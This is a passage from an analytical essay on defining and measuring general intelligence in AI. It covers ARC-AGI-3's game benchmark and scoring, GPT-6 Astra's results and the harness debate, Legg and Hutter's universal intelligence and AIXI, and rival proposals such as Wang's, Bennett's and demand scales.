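| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are out of date, since OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-5, but they still show that a list of abilities can reveal gaps that a single test can't. GPT-5 earned 36 of the 40 points for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but only 21 of the other 60. It got nothing for storing new long-term memories, the weakness Richard Sutton criticizes when he says that language models stop learning once people start using them.

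The total depends heavily on the equal weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to reward breadth, and the psychological theory doesn't require them. Someone who cared mostly about office work might weight the first four domains more and report a score near 90. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, similarly separates the theory, which psychologists developed independently of AI, from the later decisions about weights and tests. It says researchers should disclose those decisions. It also finds that the systems of 2025 clearly fail the definition, because a machine has to match the adult across the whole profile.

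Psychologists made the list by looking for differences between people, so it also leaves out abilities that no person has. Burnell and colleagues mention that AI systems can already perceive with laser rangefinders and generate images directly. These abilities don't count in a human inventory, however useful they are.

### Chollet's measure of learning

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a list of skills doesn't measure intelligence, because developers can give a system skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system uses its knowledge and experience to gain skill at new tasks.

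For each task in a chosen range, his formula roughly multiplies the skill the system reaches by how far the task lies from anything the system was prepared for. It divides the result by the sum of the system's priors (what it knew at the start) and the experience it used while learning. It then averages over all the tasks, giving more weight to those that matter more. AlphaZero reached great skill at chess but needed millions of games, so it would score much lower on this measure than its strength suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues' Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence also relies on the speed of learning.

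Chollet argues that no system learns efficiently at everything, so all intelligence is relative to a range of tasks. He considers a comparison of two systems fair only if they face the same range and start with similar knowledge. He concludes that researchers should measure general AI against people, with tests that assume only the core knowledge that infants have. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, adds that his tests draw on only part of this core knowledge.

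The premises are sound, but they show only that a machine and whatever it is compared with must be tested on the same range of tasks. That range need not be human, since one could compare two machines on tasks no person can do. Chollet's choice of a human range makes practical sense because people are the only agreed example of general intelligence and testers can hire them.

Language models are hard to score with the formula because they are trained on trillions of words before the test. If a tester counted all of that as experience, the models would look very inefficient however well they performed. Chollet's tests deal with this by using puzzles so unusual that earlier training shouldn't help. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

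The method works only while the puzzles are unfamiliar to the models. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, thinks models became too familiar with the first two versions by training on similar puzzles. Its evidence includes a test that gave Google's Gemini 3 puzzles with numbers in place of colours. The model's written reasoning correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although the instructions did not mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour.

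### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Nothing moves until the player does, so quick reflexes don't help, and the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys or flowers. They also rejected any game in which random play could win a level, other than the easy opening one, more than once in 10,000 attempts.

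The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level a machine completes, the score is

(human's actions ÷ machine's actions)²

A machine that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline earns 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many earns 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, with level 1 having a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a machine matches the baseline on the first two levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the next two, and never finishes the last. Its score for the game is

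(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 ≈ 32 per cent

The overall score is the average over all the games.

In practice a machine can't score the 1 per cent in the example. To save money, ARC Prize stops an official run once the machine has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4 per cent.

### Who the human baseline is

ARC Prize tested just under 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, about ten for each game, and didn't select them for skill at puzzles. It kept a game only if at least two people finished every level on their first attempt. This is why it says people can solve 100 per cent of the games.

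The statement doesn't mean that a typical person can solve a typical game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones the foundation uses for official scores. People won 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. In one game every player finished, but in another only 2 of 14 did.

The human baseline for scoring machines has also changed. At launch it was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. ARC Prize found that this baseline depended too much on luck, because a player who happened to make the right early choice could set a standard that others had no way to meet. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median.

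ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* now sets the scoring baseline at the "upper median" of the people who completed a level. If four people did, the foundation ranks them by number of actions and takes the third. When it later reported how often GPT-6 Astra beat people, it used the ordinary median number of actions among those who completed each level. The two figures are the same for an odd number of players and can differ slightly for an even number. Both leave out people who gave up on a level, so "the median person" in reports about Astra is the median of those who succeeded, which is harder to beat than the median of everyone who tried.

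momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the contrast between 100 per cent for people and under 1 per cent for machines "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to get the result. The complaint is right about the human figure, which is 100 per cent only because of how ARC Prize defines it. It is weaker on the machines. Since a run stops at five times the human number of actions, scoring without the square could have raised a model's result at most about fivefold. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent, so it would still have had no more than about 2.5.

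momom2 also objects that the score barely measures play that is better than human. ARC Prize caps the credit for each level at 1.15 and the total at 100 per cent, so the test shows that a machine has passed the baseline but says little about how far.

### From under 1 per cent to 100

At launch, the leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored even lower than Opus 4.6. By the end of July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent.

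OpenAI blamed the harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes back its moves. The official harness was deliberately plain and discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes running the same model with its reasoning kept between moves and older material summarized instead of cut off. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize answered that it used one set-up for everyone to keep the comparison fair.

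When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it in two setups. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" uses OpenAI's own tools for preserving the model's reasoning. The table gives scores on the 55 semi-private games and the cost of each run to the nearest $100, at several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

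| Reasoning | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,100 | 98.6%, $17,300 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,700 | 99.9%, $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,200 | 98.0%, $21,300 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,800 | 96.7%, $23,500 |

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of the levels, and about half as many on average.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) treats the gap between the two columns as the main finding. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that outside researchers attribute the scores to heavy prompt optimization. That doesn't seem to fit the adapter, which, according to ARC Prize, preserves Astra's own reasoning and contains no advice about the games. ARC Prize had seen such advice in a harness built by a team at Duke University, which raised Opus 4.6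 from 0 to 97 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another. With the adapter, Astra averaged 99.9 per cent over 55 games, so it can't have scored 0 on any of them. In one respect, the adapter also comes closer than the standard harness to the conditions in the test centre, where people could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 99.09 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 for Claude Fable 5.2, both from November 2026, and 100.00 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, from 17 November. The list combines scores from the two set-ups without labelling them, and its 99.95 for GPT-6 is the adapter result. Smaller models are still far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on the older grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55 on the games, so doing well on the puzzles evidently doesn't mean doing well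 on the games.

### What a solved game costs

People are still much cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid each participant at least $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or roughly $12.78 per attempt. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, which is nearly 27 times as much. The gap narrows to about ten times if one counts only the games that people finish, because at the success rate on the public games, each one costs about $35 in fees and bonuses.

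ARC Prize also compares Astra's cost with the cost of the energy a human brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a session, which costs 0.6 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is 0.067 cents a game, which makes Astra about half a million times as expensive as a person. The comparison is unfair because Astra's price also covers chips, buildings and staff, while the brain's figure covers only electricity. A fair comparison would use only the electricity that Astra consumed.

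Chollet's formula has no term for money or energy, and ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions. ARC Prize treats the number of actions as a proxy for all the resources a player might use, but Astra used few actions and a great deal of computation.

### Why the makers don't call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it published the human data in the spring, it presented them as evidence that AGI did not yet exist. It said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and repeated this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules, no element of chance and definite goals, unlike most of what people have to learn.

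The two statements are consistent if a machine that can't learn simple games as people do lacks some human skill, while one that can may still lack others. The leading language models, for example, could hardly get a dish into a dishwasher in November. A test of this kind can therefore never confirm that a machine is an AGI. ARC Prize says the gap it measures is "definitionally a moving target" and is already considering how to test machines that improve themselves or invent things.

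The result also contradicted the makers' expectation that even a machine able to solve the games would need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. They found that the leading models either fail to understand a game or finish it in about as many actions as people do. Astra kept short notes in an algebra-like notation that it made up for each game, recording where things were and which moves had to come next. The makers had also planned to keep official scores free of any special harness, but they now publish scores both with and without one.

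### The claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman was less cautious, saying at Astra's launch that people might one day decide AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model. AGI Society quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

The society responded by collecting the tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed and listing Astra's results beside them. The collection includes Nilsson's employment test and the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. It also includes ten tasks proposed by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count success at eight as strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The society found that none of the tests is generally accepted and that nobody had tried Astra on some of them. For Turing's imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

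Astra's scores on ordinary benchmarks were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The society also warned against crediting one system with what another did. In the same weeks OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the solution, and Astra formalized and checked it. A company may therefore have several systems that together do most of what people do before it has one that does so alone.

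### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026, a month before ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued that the question of whether machines have general intelligence was already settled and that no single test was needed. They reason that we judge whether other people are intelligent from what they do, and should judge machines the same way. Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The middle tier is olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues conclude that the leading models have passed the lower two tiers, and that requiring the highest would imply that almost nobody has general intelligence.

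Comparing machines with people is most useful as a reply to anyone who demands perfection from a machine. It is a weaker way to infer a machine's other abilities. A machine that wins an olympiad medal may lack the abilities that usually go with one in people, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point about IQ scores. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by testing each ability separately, and the leading model of a few months earlier scored 57 per cent on their measure.

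Quattrociocchi and colleagues object to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. In a 1964 experiment they cite, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among pictures they had never seen, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason about people in general. In a more recent experiment, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but people withheld judgment when the evidence was thin, while the models gave confident answers even when the material was explicitly uncertain.

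This is a good argument for better tests, but not for giving up on testing behaviour. The models' overconfidence is itself behaviour, and the experimenters found it by looking at more than the final rating. If a machine's different way of working matters because it will fail in unfamiliar situations, testers can look for those failures. ARC-AGI-3 does this in a small world, and the leading models no longer fail there. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discounted the models' mathematical proofs as rapid recombination of known techniques. That was fair for the minor problems they had in mind, but it is harder to apply to Navier–Stokes.

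*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mind is what it does. Someone who rejects that theory can accept every test result and still deny that the machine thinks. The dispute is then no longer about ability, so no benchmark can help settle it.

### Unfair comparisons in both directions

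Chen and colleagues urged readers to avoid "anthropocentric biases", according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) had already described two of them. Auxiliary oversight is wrongly blaming a model's failure on a lack of ability when something else caused it. Mechanistic chauvinism is dismissing a model's ability just because the model doesn't exercise it the way people do.

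GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent is a plausible case of auxiliary oversight, since the model did about three times better when it could keep its reasoning. Spelling is another plausible case. Burnell and colleagues point out that a language model receives text already cut into pieces, so it doesn't see letters as a reader does. A failure to count the letters in a word may reflect how the text reaches the model more than how well it reasons. Quattrociocchi and colleagues come close to mechanistic chauvinism when they argue only from a difference in criteria, but not when they point to overconfidence, which would be a fault in a person too.

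Comparisons can also favour the machine. If a model can search the internet during a history test, the test measures its search ability rather than its memory. In another set-up, ARC Prize let Astra write programs, and the model built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. The foundation doesn't compare those results directly with people's, because its human participants didn't even have a scratch pad. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people whatever tools the machine has. This makes the comparison fair, but the baseline becomes a person with a computer. Their alternative is to test the model without tools, which is getting harder because companies don't disclose which tools run in the background.

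Millière and Rathkopf conclude that both success and failure are only provisional evidence, since a model can be right or wrong for the wrong reasons. They recommend looking inside the network to see whether some outside factor interfered, but warn that researchers may read human ideas into what they find. Comparing how people and models play is easier. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) describes 64 people who talked through their thoughts while playing the public ARC games. It includes 144 winning runs, with almost 137,000 actions, for comparison with the recorded reasoning of language models. These data can show whether people and models explore in similar ways, which the score can't, but only for people who won.

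In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) see a problem with giving models tests designed for people. They count this among five assumptions that researchers carry over from humans, along with the idea that a model should reason in ordinary language. They accept that such assumptions are often useful, but think they also keep researchers from trying other methods. An exam for people can leave out abilities that everyone has, because nobody needs to check them. If a machine lacks some of those abilities, the exam may not show it.

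## Can general intelligence be defined without reference to humans?

A score that compares a machine with people leaves out abilities that no person has, and it depends on which people take the test. An IQ score has the same limits because it only places someone within a group. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted an absolute measure that would apply to a person, a dog, a fly, a robot or a chatbot. Their definition does not refer to people, whereas Legg's recent forecasts define minimal AGI by what ordinary people can do.

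A tester can't assume that a fly or an unfamiliar machine understands instructions. Animal trainers have the same problem and solve it by using food as a reward. Legg and Hutter therefore used the reinforcement learning framework, in which rewards take the place of instructions.

### Universal intelligence

Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. After each action the agent takes, the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player wins a dollar for correctly guessing whether two tossed coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads. The player is the agent and the game is the environment. With fair coins the best guess is always 1, but a good agent notices if the coins are biased and changes its guess.

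The formal definition gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π, the agent, is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. It can describe a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons.
- μ, an environment, is the matching rule for what comes back. It takes the history and gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.
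- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of length.

Legg and Hutter limit the total reward an environment can give, so they don't have to choose a single rule for weighing later rewards against earlier ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then earns 1 a round. After 100 rounds the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. In Legg and Hutter's measure, that depends on how each environment spreads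 its limited reward over time.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but it then gives 58, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Because simple environments count for more, an agent that expects simple patterns will tend to score well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging decisions across many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the definition.

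In an example with only two environments, one has K = 3 and a weight of 2⁻³, or 1/8, and the other has K = 10 and a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The first therefore counts 128 times as much as the second. The agents and their rewards in this example are invented.

| Agent | Reward in the simple environment (K = 3) | Reward in the complex environment (K = 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 × 1/8 + 1.0 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.013 |
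| Generalist | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.113 |

The generalist scores more than eight times as high. The specialist's perfect result in the complex environment adds less to its score than a gain of 0.01 in the simple one would. Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to conclude that Deep Blue would score very low, because chess carries little weight and Deep Blue would fail in even the most trivial other environments. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation would score higher.

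The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. A complex environment is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score, and the measure comes from that work. AIXI considers every computable environment and gives each its weight of 2^(−K). After each observation, it adjusts the weights according to how well each environment predicted what happened. It then works through every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, using these weights to average over the environments that remain possible. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because it tries an unfamiliar action whenever it expects the information to lead to more reward later.

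No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, including those still running that haven't produced anything. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Even if K, the length of the shortest program, were known, working through every possible future would take far too long.

Programmers can write approximations of AIXI that improve with more computing power. But the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter both worked on. The report also explains that AIXI can't treat itself or another AIXI as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. *Embedded Universal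 Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that can.

### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. Any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to K, which hardly matters for a trillion-bit string. But the universal intelligence score uses K in an exponent, so a ten-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 1,024.

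In the toy case, suppose a different reference machine gives the simple environment K = 10 and the complex one K = 3. The specialist now scores about 0.125 and the generalist about 0.013, so their order has reversed even though neither agent has changed.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They describe an environment in which whatever AIXI does first leads to zero reward for ever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. Some reference machines give this environment a weight of 0.999, so AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also proved that for any behaviour a program could carry out, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it comes as close as one likes to the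 highest score.

AIXI also goes wrong if its weights come from a bad machine. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" set of weights that strongly favours a world that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain dogma, but never gives it reward again if it deviates. Everything AIXI sees while following the dogma fits this belief, and it won't risk testing the belief unless it expects almost no reward from obeying. When predicting a string of 0s and 1s for reward, such an AIXI could keep getting only one digit in three right, which is worse than guessing.

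This undermines the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent in an absolute sense. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the reference machine. In pure prediction, by contrast, a bad choice of machine adds only a limited number of errors.

### Replies to the objection

Legg and Hutter had noticed in 2007 that their measure depends on the choice of reference machine, and suggested allowing only simple ones. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents. The rigged machines look unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller looked for a stable average over all universal machines, based on how easily each can imitate the others, but no such average exists.

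Another suggestion is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine can run each other's programs with short translators. Leike and Hutter point out that someone would still have to choose the standard. The requirement could also admit machines that make AIXI dogmatic. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, a machine whose dogma holds until AIXI expects less than 1 per cent of the maximum reward needs at most 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The bound on the extra bits the standard machine needs to run that machine's programs rises with the complexity of the dogma, so it is lowest for simple dogmas such as doing nothing.

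Others have tried to make AIXI explore more. One version, BayesExp, eventually does about as well as possible on average, whatever the reference machine. But it has to take actions that, by its own calculations, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by entering a trap where no agent could earn much reward, since it is then doing as well as possible there. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* doubts that forced exploration can rescue an agent from bad weights, because the weighted environments may include some that cause disaster only after the exploration ends. Even if these changes help the agent, the score still needs a reference machine.

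Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a predictor on it, so that experience would replace an arbitrary machine. This is sensible engineering, but people would decide which sources are interesting.

The objection rules out a single neutral ranking, but it doesn't make every ranking equally good. Anyone who uses the measure has to choose a machine and defend the choice, much as Majumdar requires testers to state which tasks they count and how much weight each one gets.

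### Tests built on the same idea

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had proposed one in 2010, which they called an anytime intelligence test. They replaced K with a quantity that also counts a program's running time and is therefore computable. The test gives the subject a series of small environments, starting with very simple, short ones, and raises or lowers the complexity according to how well the subject does. The tester can stop at any time and get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. In principle it would suit a child, an ape or a program, whether fast or slow.

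Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also balanced the rewards so that random behaviour averages zero, and excluded environments in which the subject can reach a point where its actions no longer matter. This rules out traps like those Leike and Hutter later used, but it also leaves out the irreversible mistakes that people and animals make in real life.

In 2011 they and their colleagues gave a simplified version to people and to Q-learning, a basic trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Q-learning did about as well as the people. Legg and Hutter had wondered whether this might happen, because much of the brain is specialized for handling information from the human senses. But the more likely explanation is that small, simple environments don't require much intelligence. A test on which people and Q-learning score about the same leaves out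 most of what people mean by general ability.

Hernández-Orallo has also worked since the 1990s on the C-test, in which the subject predicts the next item in a series, as in an IQ test. Unlike in an IQ test, each question's difficulty is calculated using the theory of computation. The series a, d, g, j has a difficulty of 9, and c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a difficulty of 14. The test includes a series only if no other rule of similar length gives a different answer. The series a, b, b, c, c is excluded because "the nth letter n times" continues with c and "one a, then each later letter twice" continues with d. Legg and Hutter think the C-test is the most closely related to their own measure, but criticize it because the subject observes without acting.

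#### A language model as the reference machine

The newest version, described by Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a language model as the reference machine. Its questions can draw on knowledge as well as logic. For example, the series Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro follows the Mediterranean coast clockwise. To find a question's difficulty, the examiner looks for the cheapest hint that lets a small language model continue the series. The difficulty is

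difficulty = −log₂(probability of the hint) + log₂(number of steps)

where the probability is the one that the model assigns to the hint after seeing the series, and the steps are the pieces of text that it processes before it answers. A hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10 bits, and 1,024 steps of reasoning cost another 10, which makes 20 bits.

A weak examiner can set questions for a much stronger machine in this way because it starts from the rule and works out the series, while the examinee has to find the rule from the series. Of 151 candidate questions, 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B as the reference machine. Twelve language models then had to give the next five items of each series. Success fell as difficulty rose (a correlation of −0.79). GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, solved two thirds of the questions at a difficulty of 129 bits and one third at 190 bits. The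 hardest question was at 380 bits. Ten of the models also appear in Epoch AI's capability index, which ranks them in largely the same order as this test.

Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with two other small models as reference machines, a rare practical test of the objection. The table shows the difficulty, in bits, at which each examinee's success rate falls to two thirds.

| Examinee | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 reasoning | Qwen3-8B |
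|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 129 | 125 | 194 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 119 | 128 | 176 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 116 | 130 | 167 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 122 | 166 |
| GPT-5 nano | 88 | 82 | 127 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69 | 59 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59 | 71 | 89 |

The scores in bits depend heavily on the reference machine. Qwen3-8B needs longer hints, so the same examinees look much better, and the figure of 194 is above its hardest question, at 190. The ranking is much more stable. The same four models take the top four places in every column, though not always in the same order, and the last two change places. This is roughly what Legg and Hutter predicted for a change of reasonable machine. But the three reference machines all learned from human writing, and they didn't approve the same questions, so the table can't show how a really different machine would change the results.

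### Intelligence under limited resources

Pei Wang, another long-standing AGI researcher, objects to the starting point of universal intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, meaning that it never has all the facts or time it needs to find the best answer. AIXI, by contrast, has unlimited time and starts with every possible hypothesis.

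Legg and Hutter reply that including limited resources in the definition of intelligence is either unnecessary or wrong. They argue that if every real machine has limited resources, there is no need to mention them, and that if someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would be as intelligent as a person, and that its smaller brain would not make it more so.

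The rat is a good argument against scoring machines by efficiency, but Wang's condition is that a system must adapt with insufficient resources. A pocket calculator has limited resources but always enough for its one job, so by his definition it isn't showing intelligence when it adds. The condition therefore separates some real machines from others. But it offers no scale, so it may be impossible to compare two systems that both meet it.

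Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, builds on Wang. He argues that a program's success depends on the hardware that runs it and on the world around it, including whoever judges the result. The same program can succeed on one machine and fail on another, so he thinks it is pointless to rate the program alone. He calls this mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought the mind acted on the body through the pineal gland. Bennett thinks AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine.

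Bennett's charge is only partly fair to Legg and Hutter. Their agent is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, so it can describe a whole robot or a person as easily as a piece of software. Bennett's objection to the weights is stronger, because the complexity of an environment does depend on what interprets it, but this repeats the reference-machine objection.

In Bennett's account, one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and some others. This definition avoids weights, but it leaves many pairs unranked, such as a person and a squirrel that remembers thousands of acorns. His threshold for AGI is an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to plan useful experiments, learn what causes what, and balance gathering knowledge against using it.

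AI systems have settled famous mathematical questions, but science also involves handling the physical world. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), human scientists are still better at physical grounding, at the unwritten know-how of experiments, and at telling important questions from merely tractable ones, so today's systems are not AGI by Bennett's standard. His standard is clearly better than "most cognitive tasks" at describing what the machine should be able to do, but it still compares the machine with a person.

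### Rating the task instead of the test-taker

Another approach is to measure what each task demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating a question from 0 to 5 or above on one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. The Sally–Anne task, another test of whether someone understands false beliefs, might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings.

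A machine's results on these questions then give it an ability level on each scale, which doesn't depend on how any other machine did. Suppose a system has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is at level 2 and the task needs level 4. An ordinary benchmark score, such as DeepSeek-R1's average of 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition, doesn't reveal which questions the model would get wrong, or why.

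Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models in this way. The ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods that didn't use them, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. The researchers also rated features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. One is volume, as in an exercise of ten easy sums that counts as correct only if all ten are right.

The scales use categories that come from people, although they don't rank machines among people. Zhou and colleagues began with a list of abilities drawn from human psychology, animal research and AI, and wanted scales that people could understand. They left out working memory and processing speed, which they thought revealed little about machines. *Scales++* (2025), which uses ratings on these scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, lists 16 of the dimensions, including customary knowledge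 and social cognition. None of them would detect an ability like predicting from a retina whether someone smokes. Researchers can add a scale for such an ability, but they would have to notice it first.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Can testers measure it? | Where people come back in | Help for builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Only roughly, by sampling environments | In the choice of reference machine | An ideal agent that no computer can run |
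| Anytime test | Yes, in a simplified form | In the choice of the class of environments | None |
| C-test with a language model | Yes | In the questions and in the reference machine | None |
| Wang's definition | No, it gives no score | Nowhere directly | A strict condition on how the system must work |
| Bennett's artificial scientist | Not yet | In the human scientist who sets the standard | Advice on combining methods |
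| Demand scales | Yes | In the list of abilities | A diagnosis of what a system lacks |

The measures that testers have managed to use on today's models draw on human knowledge or human categories. Hernández-Orallo does so openly, arguing that a language model makes a question's difficulty meaningful to people and conceding that his questions are in English and lean towards Western culture. But he calculates each question's difficulty instead of basing it on how many people answer correctly, so a test can use human material and still measure performance beyond the human level.

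Human interests can also enter definitions that look neutral. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce new ones. The definition applies to any species, so pigeons that learned in a few weeks to recognize breast cancer on microscope slides count as intelligent at that task. But someone has to choose the concepts, and Ng accepts that the ones people study most tend to be those that serve human needs. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids this choice by including every computable environment, but that also makes its value impossible to calculate.

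Genewein and colleagues make the strongest case for universal intelligence as a guide to building a general intelligence. Predicting text well is mathematically the same as compressing it well, so they see pretraining as a limited approximation to the universal predictor inside AIXI, and one that improves with scale. The theory suggests adding explicit planning to the pretrained model, as builders of agents now do. Genewein and colleagues admit that the theory has not been the main force behind modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't by itself explain how to build an engine.

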